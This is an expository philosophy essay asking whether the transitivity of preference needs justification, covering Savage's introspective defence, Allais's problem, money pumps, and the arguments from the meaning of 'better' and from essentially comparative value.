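# Does the Transitivity of Preference Need a Justification?

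## What transitivity requires and what it means to call it primitive

Transitivity of preference requires anyone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, to rank A at least as high as C. It is an axiom of the standard theories of rational choice in economics and philosophy. Many people find it obvious when they first meet it. Philosophers disagree about whether it needs further support, and some deny that it holds in general.

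Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) give a well-known example of intransitive preferences in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*. A department head offers a certain Mr. S. a choice of three jobs: full professor at $5,000 (A), associate professor at $5,500 (B) or assistant professor at $6,000 (C). Mr. S. prefers A to B because the higher rank matters more to him than $500, and he prefers B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A because he thinks the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs rank. He has a sensible reason for each preference, but together they form a cycle, so whichever job he takes, he likes another better. Davidson and colleagues concluded that no reasons could be good enough to justify the whole set. They also imagined the department head charging Mr. S. for one swap after another, an early version of the money pump (a series of offers in which an agent follows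 its preferences and pays for what it could have kept for free).

Transitivity is a structural requirement, which means it concerns how attitudes fit together, whatever their content. Mr. S. could satisfy it by reversing any one of his three preferences, and it does not determine which one he should give up.

### Preference, indifference and gaps

Formal work usually starts from a single relation, weak preference, and defines the others from it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) does. "A ≽ B" means that the agent ranks A at least as high as B. For any two options there are then four possibilities:

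| | B ≽ A holds | B ≽ A fails |
|---|---|---|
| A ≽ B holds | indifference (A ∼ B) | strict preference for A (A ≻ B) |
| A ≽ B fails | strict preference for B (B ≻ A) | preferential gap |

Completeness requires an agent to rank every two options, either one above the other or as equal. This is contentious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), for instance, questions whether an agent should have to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty.

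Indifference and preferential gaps are easy to confuse, since in both cases the agent prefers neither option. They differ in how the agent responds to a small change. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls one option a "souring" of another if it is worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and an orange will prefer the orange once the apple is bruised. Someone with a preferential gap between them may still have no preference between the orange and the bruised apple, even though she prefers the sound apple to the bruised one. Gustafsson argues that without some such test the distinction would have no practical content, because one could relabel every indifference of a perfectly orthodox agent as a gap without making her any easier to exploit.

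Transitivity is the condition that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. It follows that strict preference is also transitive. Suppose A ≻ B and B ≻ C. Then A ≽ B and B ≽ C, so A ≽ C. If C ≽ A also held, then C ≽ A and A ≽ B would give C ≽ B, which contradicts B ≻ C. So A ≻ C. Similar reasoning shows that indifference is transitive and that strict preference carries through mixed chains (for example, A ∼ B and B ≻ C give A ≻ C). Transitivity also implies acyclicity, the weaker requirement that no chain of strict preferences leads back to its start.

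### Ways of being intransitive

An agent's preferences are intransitive if they fail the condition in at least one case, and a cycle like Mr. S.'s is only the most conspicuous kind of failure. Suppose he still prefers A to B and B to C, but the extra $1,000 exactly makes up for the lost rank, so he is indifferent between A and C. His strict preferences no longer form a cycle, but they are still intransitive because transitivity requires him to prefer A to C. They are also intransitive if he has a preferential gap between A and C because he cannot weigh two steps of rank against $1,000.

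Gustafsson illustrates a subtler pattern with cups of coffee containing one, two and three lumps of sugar. The drinker cares only about taste. She cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, but she can taste the difference between one and three, and she likes the sweeter cup better. So she is indifferent twice over and then has a strict preference. (If she also wants to keep her sugar intake down whenever she cannot taste a difference, she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one, which is a full cycle.)

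| Pattern | Acyclic? | Strict preference transitive? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A | no | no | yes |
| A ≻ B, B ≻ C, A ∼ C | yes | no | yes |
| A ≻ B, B ≻ C, gap between A and C | yes | no | no |
| A ≻ B, B ∼ C, A ∼ C | yes | yes | yes |

If preferences are complete, every failure of transitivity among three options has one of the gapless patterns in the table. If preferences have gaps, there are further variants in which indifference replaces one or both of the strict preferences. Showing that cycles are irrational is therefore not enough to show that transitivity is a requirement, because it takes further premises to show that the milder patterns are irrational too.

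Davidson and colleagues argued that a person who values one end of a series above the other need not be able to detect where the difference arises. He need only hold that some two neighbours in the series differ in value. This was their answer to objections such as the one the coffee case may suggest, that transitivity demands superhuman powers of taste. The answer is less convincing for a drinker who cares only about taste, since a difference she cannot taste would seem to be no difference to her. But Gustafsson points out, while defending a different principle, that she can tell neighbouring cups apart indirectly, because the one-lump cup tastes different from the three-lump cup and the two-lump cup does not.

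Some apparent failures of transitivity are actually failures of completeness. Suppose someone has no preference between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and still has none when the Boston trip costs a dollar, although she prefers the free Boston trip to the one that costs a dollar. If she is indifferent in both comparisons with Austin, her preferences are intransitive, like the coffee drinker's. But adding the dollar did not give her a preference between Austin and Boston, so by the test above she has a gap in each comparison rather than indifference. She therefore violates completeness but not transitivity, because transitivity doesn't apply to options the agent has not ranked.

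### Putting numbers on a ranking

The theory includes transitivity because it makes it possible to represent preferences with numbers. A utility function u represents a ranking if u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive.

One direction is easy, because numbers are themselves completely and transitively ordered, so any ranking that matches them must be too. For Mr. S. the function would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which would make u(A) greater than itself. Replacing the last preference with indifference does not help, since u(A) > u(B) > u(C) = u(A) is also impossible. Numbers cannot represent a gap in the ranking either, because any two numbers can be compared.

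For the other direction, we can give each option a score equal to the number of options, including itself, that it ranks at least as high as. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity every option counted towards B's score also counts towards A's, so A's score is at least as high. If A ≻ B, then A's score is strictly higher, because A counts towards its own score but not towards B's. Since the ranking is complete, it follows that A ≽ B exactly when A's score is at least as high as B's. If Mr. S. had always preferred rank to money, his three jobs would score 3, 2 and 1. With his actual preferences every job scores 2, which wrongly represents him as indifferent among them.

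The numbers 100, 7 and 0 would have served as well as 3, 2 and 1, because at this stage only their order matters. (For some infinite sets of options, such numbers exist only if a further condition holds.) Acyclicity alone guarantees less. On a finite set, it ensures that we can assign numbers so that whenever the agent strictly prefers one option to another, the preferred option gets the higher number. But we can't recover her preferences from these numbers, because one option may also have a higher number than another when she is indifferent between them or when there is a gap in her preferences.

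Expected utility theory extends the idea to prospects, which assign probabilities to outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave its best-known foundation in 1944, with four axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity (if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B) and independence (mixing the same third prospect, at the same probability, into two prospects leaves their order unchanged). An agent satisfies all four if and only if she ranks prospects by the probability-weighted average of some utility function, which is unique except for its zero point and unit. Completeness and transitivity supply the ranking, and the other two axioms govern how it responds to probabilities. Because numbers are ordered transitively, nobody who maximises expected utility can have intransitive preferences, so a successful case against transitivity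 would be a case against the whole theory. Critics have more often attacked other axioms, such as independence, for which the economist Maurice Allais produced a famous counterexample. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, singles out transitivity as the simplest and most plausible of the axioms, and he thinks it is a norm of rationality if anything is.

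### Three senses of "primitive"

People who call transitivity primitive may mean that it is unproved within a formal system, that it is credible without argument, or that it has no deeper explanation. It could be primitive in one of these senses but not in another.

Whether a system contains a proof of transitivity depends on how its author chose to organise it. Davidson and colleagues took as axioms that strict preference is transitive, that indifference is transitive, and that for any two options exactly one of A ≻ B, B ≻ A and A ∼ B holds. The transitivity of weak preference then follows as a theorem. For instance, suppose that A ≻ B and B ∼ C. If C ≻ A, then C ≻ B, and if A ∼ C, then A ∼ B. Both results contradict the suppositions, so A ≻ C. Most presentations now do the reverse, assuming that weak preference is transitive and proving that strict preference and indifference are too. Hansson,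 in *Decision theoretic foundations for axioms of rational preference*, starts from more basic ideas, namely that preferences are there to guide choice and that agents should avoid excessive costs of comparison. With an additional assumption, he derives both completeness and transitivity.

The fact that a principle is an axiom is not evidence that it is credible. Von Neumann and Morgenstern take completeness as an axiom, yet many philosophers deny that rationality requires it. Davidson and colleagues did not prove the transitivity of strict preference within their system, but they argued for it with the story of Mr. S. They also noted that the axioms by themselves do not concern rationality, since "more expensive than" among cars and "higher than" among mountains satisfy them too.

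Whether transitivity needs a justification is mainly a question about credibility. In that sense, a "primitive axiom" is a principle that is credible without support from any further principle. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel and the philosopher Avishai Margalit came close to saying this of transitivity in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (1988). They call it "perhaps gratuitous to seek justification for transitivity", since perhaps no reason for being transitive is as compelling as the requirement itself. They then list reasons anyway, all of them penalties that intransitive choosers may incur, and argue that other considerations sometimes override the requirement. This is consistent, because a principle that is credible on its own can still have arguments in its favour and can still give way in some cases.

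Explaining a principle means saying why it holds, which is different from giving someone a reason to believe it. Donald Davidson, who co-wrote the 1955 paper, later compared preference with length. He thought nobody could make sense of a measure of length if "longer than" were not transitive, and that the same was true of "preferred to". If he was right, transitivity is explained by what it is to prefer one thing to another. A person could still accept it without an argument, as people accept that "longer than" is transitive without a theory of measurement. Conversely, transitivity might be a basic fact about rationality with no further explanation, and a cautious person might still want an argument before believing it. The losses from a money pump could give that person good evidence that rationality requires transitivity, even if they are not why it does.

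Even a flawless derivation of transitivity would not show that transitivity needed one, and the fact that textbooks state it as an axiom without argument does not show that it needs no derivation.

### The norm and the description

Economists use transitivity both to predict people's choices and to judge whether those choices are rational, which is not a moral judgment. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* describes people who fall short of rationality as foolish or self-defeating, but not necessarily wicked. Experiments in which people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A count against transitivity as a universal prediction, but they don't refute it as a norm. What people say when they notice these cycles in their own choices is still relevant to whether the norm is credible.

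Both uses depend on what a preference is. If a preference were just a particular choice, Mr. S. could always reply that he made his three choices at different times, each from a ranking that was consistent at that moment. We could also never establish how he ranks more than two options. Partly for this reason, Davidson and colleagues favour treating preferences as dispositions that last over a period, and choices as evidence of them. If we learn that Mr. S. changed his mind about A and C after his first two choices, we should withdraw the charge of irrationality.

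Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, thinks that much of the debate is confused, because there is no one true theory of rationality by which to judge the axiom true or false. On his view, transitivity belongs in a model when the model's purposes require it. That is a sensible attitude to models, but it leaves open whether Mr. S. has made a mistake.

There are four main answers to the normative question. Some philosophers hold that transitivity is a primitive axiom and needs no argument. Others derive it from the meaning of "better than". The philosopher John Broome takes transitivity to be part of that meaning, so it carries over to preference if a rational preference is a judgement that one thing is better than another. Gustafsson and other defenders of money-pump arguments derive transitivity from what can happen to agents who violate it. Others deny that it is a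 general requirement of rationality. *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, for example, treats it as a constraint only in some cases.

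## The view that transitivity needs no argument

Someone who takes transitivity as a primitive axiom does not derive it from anything more credible, but can still support it by pointing to how people react when they notice that they have violated it. Savage (1972) defended his axioms in this way in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. Before stating any of them, he told readers to judge each one by asking whether they try to follow it and how they would react if they noticed themselves breaking it.

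### Savage's analogy with logic

Savage's first postulate combines completeness and transitivity. He compared the postulate with logic, which predicts people's beliefs only crudely, since anyone who fully obeyed it could give the ten-thousandth digit of π on demand. Logic is mainly valuable as a norm that helps us find inconsistencies among our beliefs and work out what else to believe. Savage wanted his postulates mainly for the same purpose, "to police my own decisions for consistency".

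His evidence for the norm is introspective. When he learns that he has preferred f to g, g to h, and h to f, he feels uncomfortable in much the same way as when he learns that some of his beliefs contradict each other. He finds it easy to reverse one of the three. Once he looks at them side by side, at least one no longer seems to him to be a preference.

Others have claimed that people in general react like this. Bar-Hillel and Margalit quote the textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957), in which Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote that a person who becomes aware of intransitivities is willing to admit the inconsistency and realign his responses. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made a similar claim in 1979, in a paper that otherwise attacked expected utility theory as a description of behaviour. These are empirical claims, so experiments on whether people accept the axioms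 can support or undermine them. If these claims are right, people treat a cycle as their own mistake and not as a discovery that the axiom is false. By contrast, people do not feel a need to correct a preference for coffee in the morning and tea in the afternoon.

The analogy with logic is loose, however. Contradictory beliefs cannot all be true, which is a good reason to be uncomfortable holding them. Preferences are not true or false, and we can say without contradiction that Mr. S. has all three of his preferences among the jobs. *The Concept of a Genuine Preference* does derive a contradiction from a cycle, but it uses transitivity as a premise, so the derivation can't persuade anyone who doubts transitivity. Savage claimed only that the postulate was "logic-like". He also remarked that the definition of preference "suggests" transitivity, but his definition does not guarantee it. Loosely,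 a person prefers f to g if he would choose f when f and g were the only acts available. The choices from three different pairs of acts are separate, and nothing in the definition prevents them from forming a cycle.

The view must therefore rest mainly on introspection, and Savage's introspection supports only part of his postulate. He reports discomfort about a cycle of strict preferences, but not about the milder failures of transitivity or about preferential gaps. A defender of the full axiom needs further intuitions about these cases, and those intuitions may be weaker.

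### Reflective equilibrium and Gilboa's test

This defence uses a method called reflective equilibrium. We start with some general principles and some judgments about particular cases. When they conflict, we revise whichever seems less credible, and we go on until they fit together. A principle is justified by surviving this process. Nelson Goodman described the method in the 1950s as the way we justify rules of inference, and John Rawls later named it and applied it to justice. If Goodman was right, the rules of logic have no better justification than this, and it would be unfair to demand more of transitivity.

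Savage described the same procedure without using its name. He thought anyone who has tentatively accepted a normative theory must study the situations in which it seems to lead her astray. She must decide by reflection, in each case, whether to keep her first impression or accept what the theory implies. He expected deduction to be of little help.

An example from Bar-Hillel and Margalit shows how we might come to trust transitivity. Suppose you are comparing flats on twelve criteria that matter equally to you, and you know only how the flats rank on each criterion. If one flat beats another on eleven of the twelve, it is very tempting to conclude that it is better. But twelve flats can be arranged in a circle so that each beats the next on eleven criteria. (Every criterion ranks the flats in the same circular order, but each puts a different flat first.) Your twelve judgments would then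 form a cycle, and you could either give up transitivity or look again at the rule of counting wins. Each flat beats the next by a single place on eleven criteria but loses to it by eleven places on the remaining one, and the rule takes no account of the size of that loss. That is a reason to distrust the rule even if you have no view about transitivity. When a principle repeatedly leads us to faults that we can recognise independently of it, we have more reason to trust it.

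The economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed a related test, which Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) quote and discuss in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. By this test, behaviour is rational for a person if she does not wish to change it after someone shows her an analysis of it. If people want to change their choices once they understand the theory, Gilboa thinks decision theorists may call the theory a success as a norm and "preach" it.

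Reflective equilibrium assesses principles, whereas Gilboa's test assesses a person's behaviour by their own reaction to an analysis of it. If Mr. S. hears the analysis and wants to change his mind about one of the jobs, his original preferences were irrational for him. If he understands it and does not want to change his mind, they were not. The result also depends on what the analysis contains. Someone who hears only the case for transitivity may give in to a confident teacher, when she might have stood by her preferences if she had also heard the case for them, so the test is fairest when she hears both.

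### The warning from Allais's problem

Principles and judgments that seem obvious can be wrong, and Savage himself provides the standard example. During a lunch break at a Paris symposium in May 1952, the economist Maurice Allais asked Savage to choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4. The table presents the gambles as lotteries in which one of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn at random.

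| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage chose Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, as many people do. Gamble 1 makes them rich for certain, and they do not want to risk that for a small chance of being richer. Gambles 3 and 4 offer nearly the same chance of winning (11% and 10%), so they choose the larger prize.

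No utility function fits both choices. If we set the utility of $0 at zero, preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 requires u($500,000) > 0.1u($2,500,000) + 0.89u($500,000), which simplifies to 0.11u($500,000) > 0.1u($2,500,000). Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 requires the reverse inequality. Together, the two choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, his counterpart of the independence axiom. Under this principle, outcomes that are the same whatever one chooses should not affect the choice.

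Savage changed his mind after thinking of the gambles as lotteries with numbered tickets. If one of tickets 12–100 is drawn, his choice within either pair makes no difference. If one of tickets 1–11 is drawn, both pairs offer the same choice, between $500,000 for certain and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He preferred the certain sum, so he kept his preference for Gamble 1, reversed his preference in the second pair, and concluded that he had corrected an error. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, ask why he reversed his second preference and not his first, since the principle requires only that the two choices match. Savage's reason was that he preferred the certain sum in the choice common to both pairs. Someone who preferred the ten chances in eleven would have reversed the first preference instead.

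Savage's first choices conflicted with the sure-thing principle, so either the choices were mistaken or the principle is false. Yet the choices came naturally to him, and he knew of no principle outside logic that people accept more readily. Transitivity could also seem obvious and be false. Savage noted that Daniel Bernoulli, in the eighteenth century, had to abandon the rule of maximising expected money because it conflicted with people's judgments. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests refocusing the dispute between Savage and Allais on transitivity and the principle that only the probabilities of outcomes should matter.

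A defender can reply that the view relies on what survives reflection, not on first impressions. Savage's testimony supports transitivity more than it supports independence. After correcting his choices between Allais's gambles, he still felt drawn to his original choices. When he found a cycle in his preferences, however, one of the preferences disappeared. This reply doesn't make transitivity certain, but an axiom can be primitive without being certain.

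### Borrowed obviousness

Another worry is that transitivity seems obvious only because "preferred to" looks like "longer than" and "heavier than". Savage's presentation encourages the comparison. He used the arithmetical sign ≤ as what he called a suggestive abbreviation for "is not preferred to". He also observed that arithmetic suggests many of the relation's properties.

Each rod has its own length, and "longer than" compares these lengths, but preferences may not work like that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in support of the philosopher Larry Temkin's doubts about transitivity, in which speed is the most salient feature when someone compares cars A and B, safety when she compares B and C, and beauty when she compares A and C. Her three comparisons need not be based on any single quantity. Bar-Hillel and Margalit make a similar point about methods of choosing.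 Our choices must be transitive if we assign a value to each option separately and take the one with the higher value, but they need not be if we compare options attribute by attribute. People who find transitivity obvious may be assuming that every option already has such a value.

Intuitions borrowed in this way can be false. Suppose three machines produce numbers independently. Machine A always gives 3. Machine B gives 2 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 5. Machine C gives 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 4. The relation "usually gives a higher number than" is not transitive here, though it is natural to expect it to be. A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. Bar-Hillel and Margalit take this example from the statistician Colin Blyth.

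The machines are also the basis for a possible reply. Once we have seen the numbers, we give up the expectation without regret and feel no pressure to deny one of the three comparisons. If the intuition about preference were borrowed in the same way, it should disappear once we see that different considerations decide different comparisons. But Mr. S. knows exactly why he has each of his preferences, and Davidson and his co-authors still thought that something had gone wrong. Savage's discomfort was also a response to his own actual preferences, not just to a formula that looked like arithmetic.

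This reply applies only when the discomfort persists. Bar-Hillel and Margalit think that in some settings a person would not be embarrassed by a cycle in her choices, even after extensive reflection. If they are right, the intuition in those settings is like the mistaken expectation about the machines, and the defender of a fully general axiom can't rely on it there.

### People who do not share the intuition

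Savage imagined a critic who seldom makes mistakes in logic but flagrantly violates the postulates because they go against his taste. The critic thinks it more sensible to follow his taste than a theory Savage made up. Savage admitted that he did not see how to refute him and could only compare his own introspection with the critic's.

The defender can say that every basic principle is in this position. Nobody can argue a person into accepting the rules of logic without using some of them, and philosophers dispute whether any argument for transitivity starts from premises firmer than transitivity itself. Restating a principle or finding a better example can also persuade people without a proof. Savage recalled a serious critic who thought von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms gratuitous until he learned that parts of their system followed from the sure-thing principle. But that critic was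 persuaded by a derivation from a principle he found more credible, so for him those parts were not primitive.

A principle can be true even if some people remain unconvinced, but reflective equilibrium treats considered judgments as evidence, so a defender who uses it cannot ignore the judgments of people who disagree. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) made a related criticism of Savage's postulates as a whole, arguing that Savage could not shield them from evidence about how people behave. We may suspect that someone who rejects an elementary rule of logic has misunderstood it. It is implausible that Bar-Hillel and Margalit have misunderstood transitivity, since they call it compelling and still deny that it always overrides other considerations.

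The defender could adopt Gilboa's test and claim only that transitivity binds those who would want to comply with it on reflection. This avoids the stalemate, but she could not then call Mr. S. irrational if he understood the analysis and kept his preferences. For anyone who thinks transitivity binds everyone, this is a more serious problem than Allais's gambles or the comparison with length.

### A requirement without an explanation

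If the view succeeds, we know that our preferences should be transitive but not why. Savage thought something needed to be said about why and when consistency is desirable, but added that he could not say much.

Savage does not say which preference in a cycle to change, only that reversing one is easy. In Allais's problem he could explain why he reversed one preference rather than the other, because the tickets drew his attention to a single question behind both pairs. Dietrich and colleagues draw on Broome, who doubts that people can generally reason their way from believing in a requirement to satisfying it. On their reading, Savage avoided this difficulty because he reasoned about the gambles themselves and did not start from a premise about what rationality requires.

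This view also leaves unclear how much transitivity matters when it conflicts with something else. If cyclic preferences are bad because they lose us money, we can estimate the loss and make an exception when there is no loss. Someone who relies on intuition alone has to consult it again in each new case.

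## The view that transitivity follows from what "better" and "prefer" mean

If John is taller than Mary and Mary is taller than Fred, then John is taller than Fred. This follows from what "taller" means. Some philosophers think the transitivity of preference has a similar explanation. On one version of this view, "better than" is transitive because of its meaning, and rational people prefer what is better, so their preferences should be transitive too. On another, transitivity is part of the concept of preference itself, so we could not attribute preferences to someone who violated it everywhere.

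### The logic of comparatives

Broome takes "better than" to be transitive because all comparatives are. He regards it as a fact of logic that, for any property F, if A is F-er than B and B is F-er than C, then A is F-er than C.

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, defend the same principle by looking at how people use these words. If a diner says that the soup is better than the salad and the salad is better than the dessert, but denies that the soup is better than the dessert, she seems to contradict herself. We react the same way to other adjectives, even one we have never heard before. Samuel Wheeler imagined someone inventing the word "glof" and saying, truly, that John is glofer than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred. We can tell that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glof" means.

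This bears on the worry that the transitivity of "better" seems obvious only because we compare it to words like "longer". If Dorr and colleagues are right, "better" behaves like "longer" because both are comparatives. They find it natural to trace the logic of comparatives to the meanings of words such as "more" and "as", though they leave the explanation open.

They claim that every sentence of this form is necessarily true, provided its words keep the same meaning throughout. They don't claim that this is trivial, or that anyone who understands "better" must accept it. Temkin and the philosopher Stuart Rachels clearly understand the word, and they have described sequences of cases in which, they argue, "better than" is not transitive. On this account, Temkin and Rachels have made a substantive mistake about logic. Dorr and colleagues do not answer their arguments, because they find the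 evidence for transitivity far more compelling than the alleged counterexamples. To that extent, Dorr and colleagues still rely on intuitions, though about a whole family of words and not just words for value.

Some phrases look like comparatives but are not transitive. Suppose three planets rank, from brightest to dimmest, Jupiter, Mars, Venus on a third of nights; Mars, Venus, Jupiter on another third; and Venus, Jupiter, Mars on the rest. Then Jupiter is brighter than Mars on most nights, Mars than Venus, and Venus than Jupiter. Dorr and colleagues reply that "brighter on most nights" is not a genuine comparative, because its meaning does not come just from combining "bright" with "-er". They could say the same of "usually gives a higher number than", the relation between Blyth's machines.

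A false comparative can show signs other than a failure to be transitive, so this reply is not empty. With a true comparative, if one thing is F and a second thing is at least as F, then the second should be F too. Suppose Hilary is interested in mathematics, and Logan is interested in nothing, though physics bores him slightly less than it bores her. Logan is then "more interested in some subject" than Hilary, even though she is interested in some subject and he is not. This is a reason, independent of transitivity, to exclude that phrase.

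"Better, all things considered" is harder to classify. If being better overall were the same as being better in most respects, it would resemble "brighter on most nights" and could form cycles. Dorr and colleagues could say that such a relation is not what we mean by "better". A critic could grant this point about the word and still hold that the cyclic relation is the one that should guide our preferences.

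The evidence from ordinary speech may also support a conclusion that some people who rely on it would reject. Dorr and colleagues use similar evidence to argue that comparatives are complete. Roughly, whenever it makes sense to ask how good two things are, one is at least as good as the other. Someone who believes that some goods are incomparable would have to explain why ordinary speech is a reliable guide to transitivity but not to completeness.

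### Degrees of goodness

The philosopher Michael Huemer derives transitivity from a definition of "better". He thinks "x is better than y" just means that x has a higher degree of goodness than y, and that a thing's degree of goodness belongs to that thing alone, as its height does. He concludes that transitivity is true by virtue of meaning and logic, which is a stronger claim than Dorr and colleagues make. He admits that a concept could work differently, but does not think it would be our concept of goodness.

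Muñoz (2022), in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, sets out an argument of this kind with three premises:

- One thing is better than another exactly when it has a higher value.
- A thing's value stays the same whatever we compare it with.
- Values are ordered like numbers on a line.

If A is better than B and B is better than C, these premises give us three fixed numbers with a > b > c. Since a > c, A is better than C. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects transitivity must reject a premise.

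Temkin rejects the premise that values stay the same. Muñoz, in *Sources of Transitivity*, shows that transitivity can fail even if they do. In his main example, Alan, Betty and Chico must all have the same snack, and all that matters is how far each of them gets what he or she wants:

| | Apples | Bananas | Cherries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good for Alan | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Good for Betty | 0 | 2 | 1 |
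| Good for Chico | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 11 | 7 | 3 |

The value of giving everyone apples is (10, 0, 1), with one dimension each for Alan, Betty and Chico. The value for bananas is (5, 2, 0), and for cherries it is (0, 1, 2). None of these values depends on what the fruit is compared with. If we add the numbers, apples come first, bananas second and cherries third. But if we rank one outcome above another when it is better on most dimensions, apples are better than bananas because they are better for Alan and Chico, bananas are better than cherries because they are better for Alan and Betty, and cherries are better than apples because they are better for Betty and Chico.

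This is Condorcet's paradox of majority voting, with dimensions of value in place of voters. It can arise even for one person, who could give three philosophers the same nine scores when judging their depth, elegance and funniness. Muñoz does not recommend the majority rule, because it ignores the size of the differences, as counting wins did with the twelve flats.

Even so, the example shows that Huemer's derivation assumes that "higher degree than" is transitive. If (10, 0, 1) can be a degree of goodness, we need a rule for deciding when one such degree is higher than another, and the rule may not be transitive. Huemer could insist that degrees must be ordered the way numbers are. That is a reasonable way to use the word, but it makes transitivity part of what a degree is. A sceptic will then ask why we should think goodness comes in degrees of that kind.

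The sceptic's position would be stronger with a less ridiculous rule. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, provides a model for one with the invented word "ertnog". If two objects differ in height by two inches or more, the taller one is more ertnog. Otherwise the heavier one is. Suppose A is 11 inches tall and weighs 5 pounds, B is 12 inches and 4 pounds, and C is 13 inches and 3 pounds. A is more ertnog than B, and B is more ertnog than C, because in each pair the heights are close and the first object is heavier. But C is more ertnog than A, because it is two inches taller. (Dorr and colleagues would presumably deny that "more ertnog" is a genuine comparative, since nobody has said what it is for something simply to be ertnog.)

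Mr. S. could be following a rule such as taking the better-paid job when two jobs differ in pay by $1,000 or more, and the higher-ranked job otherwise. The rank and pay of each job stay fixed, and he considers both every time. Muñoz finds a similar pattern in a choice Temkin says he faced between no fireplace, a fairly comfortable one for $800 and a more comfortable one for $1,100. The cheaper fireplace seemed worth $800 and the extra comfort another $300, but $1,100 seemed too much for any fireplace.

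Each of these comparisons looks reasonable by itself. But Mr. S. gives up $500 for one step in rank and another $500 for the next, then refuses to give up $1,000 for both. If the two steps matter equally to him, $1,000 must matter more than twice as much as $500. Muñoz suggests that if we found something wrong with all such rules, beyond the fact that they produce cycles, we would have a source for transitivity. The uneven treatment of the money is a candidate for this flaw. Defenders of these rules will reply that they meant large differences to count disproportionately, so pointing this out is not an objection.

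Strict betterness can also be transitive even if the full axiom fails. Muñoz mentions a proposal by the philosopher Joshua Gert on which a thing's value is a range, and one thing is better than another only if its whole range is higher. The range from 2 to 4 is higher than the range from 0 to 1, but the range from 1 to 3 is neither wholly below the first nor wholly above the second. If we treat things as equally good whenever neither is better, we get the coffee drinker's pattern of two ties and a strict difference.

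### Value that depends on the alternatives

Temkin traces the appeal of transitivity to the Internal Aspects View, on which an outcome's value depends only on its own features. He contrasts it with the Essentially Comparative View, on which the factors that matter in assessing an outcome, or how much they matter, can depend on the alternative it is compared with.

An example that Muñoz discusses shows how this could produce a cycle. Each of three possible worlds contains two of the same three people:

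| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | 10 | 5 | does not exist |
| Betty | does not exist | 20 | 5 |
| Chico | 5 | does not exist | 20 |

Suppose one world is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for no one, and that a world cannot be better or worse for someone than one in which they never exist. Then world A is better than world B because it is better for Alan, B is better than C because it is better for Betty, and C is better than A because it is better for Chico. On Temkin's view, Alan's happiness in A adds to A's value when A is compared with B, but not when it is compared with C, where Alan does not exist.

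Muñoz can describe the same cycle without values that change from one comparison to another. Each world has a fixed list of three entries, one per person, with one entry blank. When we compare two worlds, we ignore anyone whose entry is blank in either. He thinks this description is better because world B is good for Betty whatever we compare it with. But he allows that the two theories may differ only in notation, since they give the same result for any two worlds we compare.

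Handfield argues that Temkin's view gives little support to intransitivity. If value depends on which options are available, "A is better than B" is incomplete until we specify them. The natural question is whether betterness is transitive for each fixed set of options. Temkin's examples do not show that it isn't, because they compare A with B when one set is available and A with C when another is. If someone insists that only the two things being compared ever matter, a real cycle is possible. But betterness then depends only on the features of those two things, as with "ertnog", so the cycle does not come from a dependence on other available options.

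Temkin objects to this reply because we normally expect to learn in one situation that apples are better than bananas, and bananas better than carrots, and to conclude in another that apples are better than carrots. We cannot do this if transitivity holds only within a fixed set. Handfield thinks the objection overrates the value of such inferences. He adds that if we wanted betterness to be consistent across sets, we should also want to rule out A being better than B in one set and worse in another, and Temkin's own view makes that hard to guarantee. Handfield thinks it matters more for choice that transitivity within a set ensures that at least one of a finite number of options is not worse than any other.

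This reply preserves transitivity only in a weaker form. Bosco (2020), in *Defending the transitivity of “better than” in the face of axiological relativity*, notes that Temkin's term "nontransitive" covers two situations. In one, a single relation holds between A and B and between B and C but not between A and C. In the other, transitivity does not apply, because no single relation is involved in all three comparisons. Dorr and colleagues require words to keep the same meaning throughout, so they could be right about the logic of "better" even if, as in the second situation, the standard for what is better changes from one pair to the next. But preferences that followed the changing standard could form a cycle without any of them being mistaken. Ruling that out requires a claim about value, which the grammar of "better" does not provide.

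Handfield also points out that a lack of intrinsic degrees of goodness may lead to gaps in the ranking instead of cycles. He defines one object as more "fleepish" than another if it is at least two inches taller, and leaves all other pairs unranked. This relation is transitive, although no object has a degree of fleepishness of its own. But if a betterness relation ranked all outcomes completely and transitively, we could give each outcome a number, and these numbers would function much like degrees of goodness. So he thinks anyone who denies intrinsic degrees probably has to accept either incomparability or intransitivity. He prefers incomparability, partly because many philosophers already accept it.

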